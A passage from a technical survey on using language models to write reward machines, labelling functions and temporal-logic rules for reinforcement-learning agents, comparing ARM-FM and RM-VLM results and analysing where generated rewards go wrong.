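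Outside a benchmark, there is no known correct formula to check the generated one against. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) makes this point about new domains, where the only formal description of the task is the one being tested. Bayat and colleagues therefore use fixed templates to translate the formula back into English and ask the user to confirm the translation. Their template turns φ UNTIL ψ into "φ holds until ψ holds". This leaves open whether ψ has to happen, which half the students in the logic course got wrong, so a user could approve the sentence and still get the wrong rule.

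*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* has the models explain each formula phrase by phrase. This makes errors easier to locate, but the model writing the explanation may have misread the requirement.

### Writing the whole reward machine

A translated formula still lacks a labelling function and rewards. In *ARM-FM*, Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) have language models write both, as well as the rules. A generator model receives a description and a picture of the task and writes a reward machine. A critic model checks the machine against a list of requirements, such as having few states and penalising lost progress, and the generator revises it over several rounds. The models also write the labelling function in Python and a short English instruction for each state.

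For a grid with a key, a door and a goal square, the models wrote a machine that gives a reward of 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.3 for opening the door and 1 for reaching the goal. It subtracts 0.2 if the agent drops the key before opening the door. During training, the agent receives these rewards in addition to the environment's own. It also receives a numerical encoding of the current instruction. "Pick up a blue key" and "pick up a red key" have similar encodings, so the agent can reuse what it learned from one for the other.

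GPT-4o wrote the machines for the main experiments, which used three runs per method.

- In MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds, the agent with the machine was the only one to solve three long tasks with several keys, doors or obstacles. The agents without it made no progress, even with a bonus for curiosity.
- In Craftium, a three-dimensional world like Minecraft, the agent had to gather wood, stone and iron before it could mine a diamond, and the environment rewarded only the diamond. With the machine, it completed the sequence consistently. Without it, the agent got almost nowhere.
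- In Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, the machine raised success rates on most tasks compared with a reward for success alone.

These comparisons show that a generated machine can be far better than a sparse reward. They do not include an expert-written machine, so they do not show how much quality the designer loses by using a generated one instead.

Creus Castanyer and colleagues also had open models of various sizes write machines and labelling code for 1,000 grid tasks. Larger models were correct more often, and one, Mistral-Small, was better at writing the machines than the labelling code. Another language model did the scoring, and it belonged to the same Qwen family as one of the best-scoring generators. Agents trained on only a few of the tasks, so for most of them it is unknown whether an agent would have learned anything from the machine.

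### Reading the labels from images

The labelling code in ARM-FM reads the simulator's internal data, such as what the agent is carrying, which a robot with only a camera doesn't have. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a classifier to do the labelling, using episodes in which the true propositions are marked at every step. The classifier works for any reward machine that uses the same propositions, but marking the episodes takes effort.

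*RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of that work with a vision-language model. A language model first writes the propositions and the reward machine. The vision-language model then answers one question about recorded images for each proposition, such as "Is the drawer open?"

Because the answers can be wrong, the program keeps a probability for each state of the machine, taking into account how often each label is wrong and which labels can occur together. In one example, an agent on an 8-by-8 grid has to reach a red object, and every object has both a colour and a shape. Suppose the model detects a true proposition 90% of the time and reports a false one 5% of the time. If the model reports "red" but no shape, a false alarm on an empty square is more likely than a real object whose shape the model missed, so the program still gives a 94% probability that the agent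 has not reached a red object. If the model reports "red" and "circle", the probability that the agent has reached one rises to 84%.

The table shows success rates for six of the 12 tasks, averaged over five runs. In the first column of results, the vision-language model judged the whole task instead of single propositions.

| Task | Model judges whole task | RM-VLM | Same method, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
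| Grid: red, green, then blue triangle | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Robot arm: open drawer and window | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Robot arm: close and lock both | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Robot arm: cube in drawer, window open | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| 3D room: pick up a ball, a box, then a ball | 0.44 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 3D room: three balls in order, never a box | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.58 |

The third row shows how much poor labels can hurt performance. The vision-language model labeled "the window is open" correctly only 59% of the time. The window was open in 36% of the images, so always answering "no" would have been right 64% of the time. A different learning algorithm reached 0.92 on this task with the same labels, although it did worse on the tasks with the cube.

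Small error rates also add up over an episode. When the researchers flipped each label in the grid with a probability of 2%, a program that treated every label as correct lost track of the machine's state in 46% of episodes on a task with six objects. The agent's success rate fell to 0.55, compared with 0.79 for the agent that used probabilities. The probability calculation still treats errors at successive steps as independent, the same assumption that led robots to dig in the same place repeatedly in the gold example. If the camera misreads a half-open window in the same way at every step, the probability the program assigns to the wrong answer will gradually approach 1.

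Parac and colleagues tested the two halves of the method separately. The language model wrote its own propositions and a correct machine in 114 of 120 attempts, but the agents in the table trained with propositions and machines written by experts. The recorded episodes were also unusually helpful. In the grid, for example, the policy that produced them took the shortest route to the next useful object on 70% of its steps. Agents trained from scratch in the grid did as well with labels from the vision-language model as with labels from the classifier in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*.

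### What a person still has to check

| Source | Syntax | Labels | Missing steps | Size of rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Correct by design | Supplied by a person | Whatever the expert never does | No rewards, but the advice needs a strength |
| Questions about traces | Correct by design | Supplied by a person | Anything beyond the size limit | No rewards |
| Causal templates | Correct by design | Supplied by a person | Conditions outside the template | Depends on the units of each variable |
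| Translated sentences | Usually correct | Supplied by a person | Whatever the sentence omits | No rewards |
| ARM-FM | Needs a check | Code needs a check | Needs a check | Needs a check |
| RM-VLM | Occasionally malformed | Error rates need measuring | Whatever the description omits | Partly calculated |

Syntax is the easiest to check because a program can do it. All six of RM-VLM's failed attempts were malformed machines, for example with two possible next states for the same labels. The Craftium machine printed in the ARM-FM paper also has a formal error. It attaches the rewards for stone, iron and diamond to the first state, which has no transitions for them, so the machine would reward only wood. The trained agent learned to collect all four, so the error is probably only in the printed version, but a short program would have caught it. Passing such a check is weak evidence that a rule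 is correct. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), 93.7% of the translated formulas were well-formed, but only 27.8% had the right meaning.

Errors in the labels are harder to notice because the machine looks right. One MiniGrid machine gives a reward of 0.3 when the agent enters the goal room and 1 when it picks up the ball. The generated code for "entered the goal room" returns true whenever the agent is in the leftmost five columns, and a comment in the code describes this as an "example check". If the ball is in those columns, the agent triggers the smaller reward as it enters them, which stops the machine before it can give the larger one. The agent still solved the task, perhaps because the environment rewards success separately.

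People had to find the missing steps in two MiniGrid tasks. One machine had no transition for dropping the key after picking it up. Another gave too few rewards along the way, so a person suggested rewarding the agent for passing through doors or entering new rooms. The language models revised both machines correctly after receiving people's comments. They needed no help with Craftium, probably because they were trained on a lot of text about Minecraft. A designer with an unfamiliar task will probably have to supply more of the steps.

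In Meta-World, the size of the rewards led the robot to grasp the object and then leave it where it was. A person fixed this by rescaling the rewards. Creus Castanyer and colleagues argue that their machines leave the best policy unchanged if no loop through the machine gives a positive total and the final reward is larger than everything the agent can collect without finishing. They state that all their machines meet these conditions, but the Meta-World machine they print does not. It gives 0.20 for approaching the object and 0.40 for grasping it, and subtracts only 0.40 when the robot lets go. Each round of approaching, grasping and dropping therefore earns 0.20, and 15 rounds earn 3.00, more than the 2.90 the machine gives for completing the task.

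The two conditions are also too weak when outcomes depend on chance. In the grid with the key and the door, an agent that always opens the door but never reaches the goal earns 0.5. An agent that completes the task 15% of the time and otherwise earns nothing averages 0.15 × 2.5 = 0.375, including the environment's own point for success. The first agent therefore earns more under the generated rewards, although it never completes the task.

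Potentials avoid both problems if the designer sets them to zero at the end of the episode. In the Meta-World machine, with potentials of 0 at the start, 0.2 near the object and 0.6 after grasping it, the robot would lose the full 0.6 when it lets go. A program can also calculate the potentials from the machine, as Camacho and colleagues did and as Parac and colleagues do for their extra rewards. The language model then only has to get the order of the steps right, which it does more reliably than it chooses numbers.
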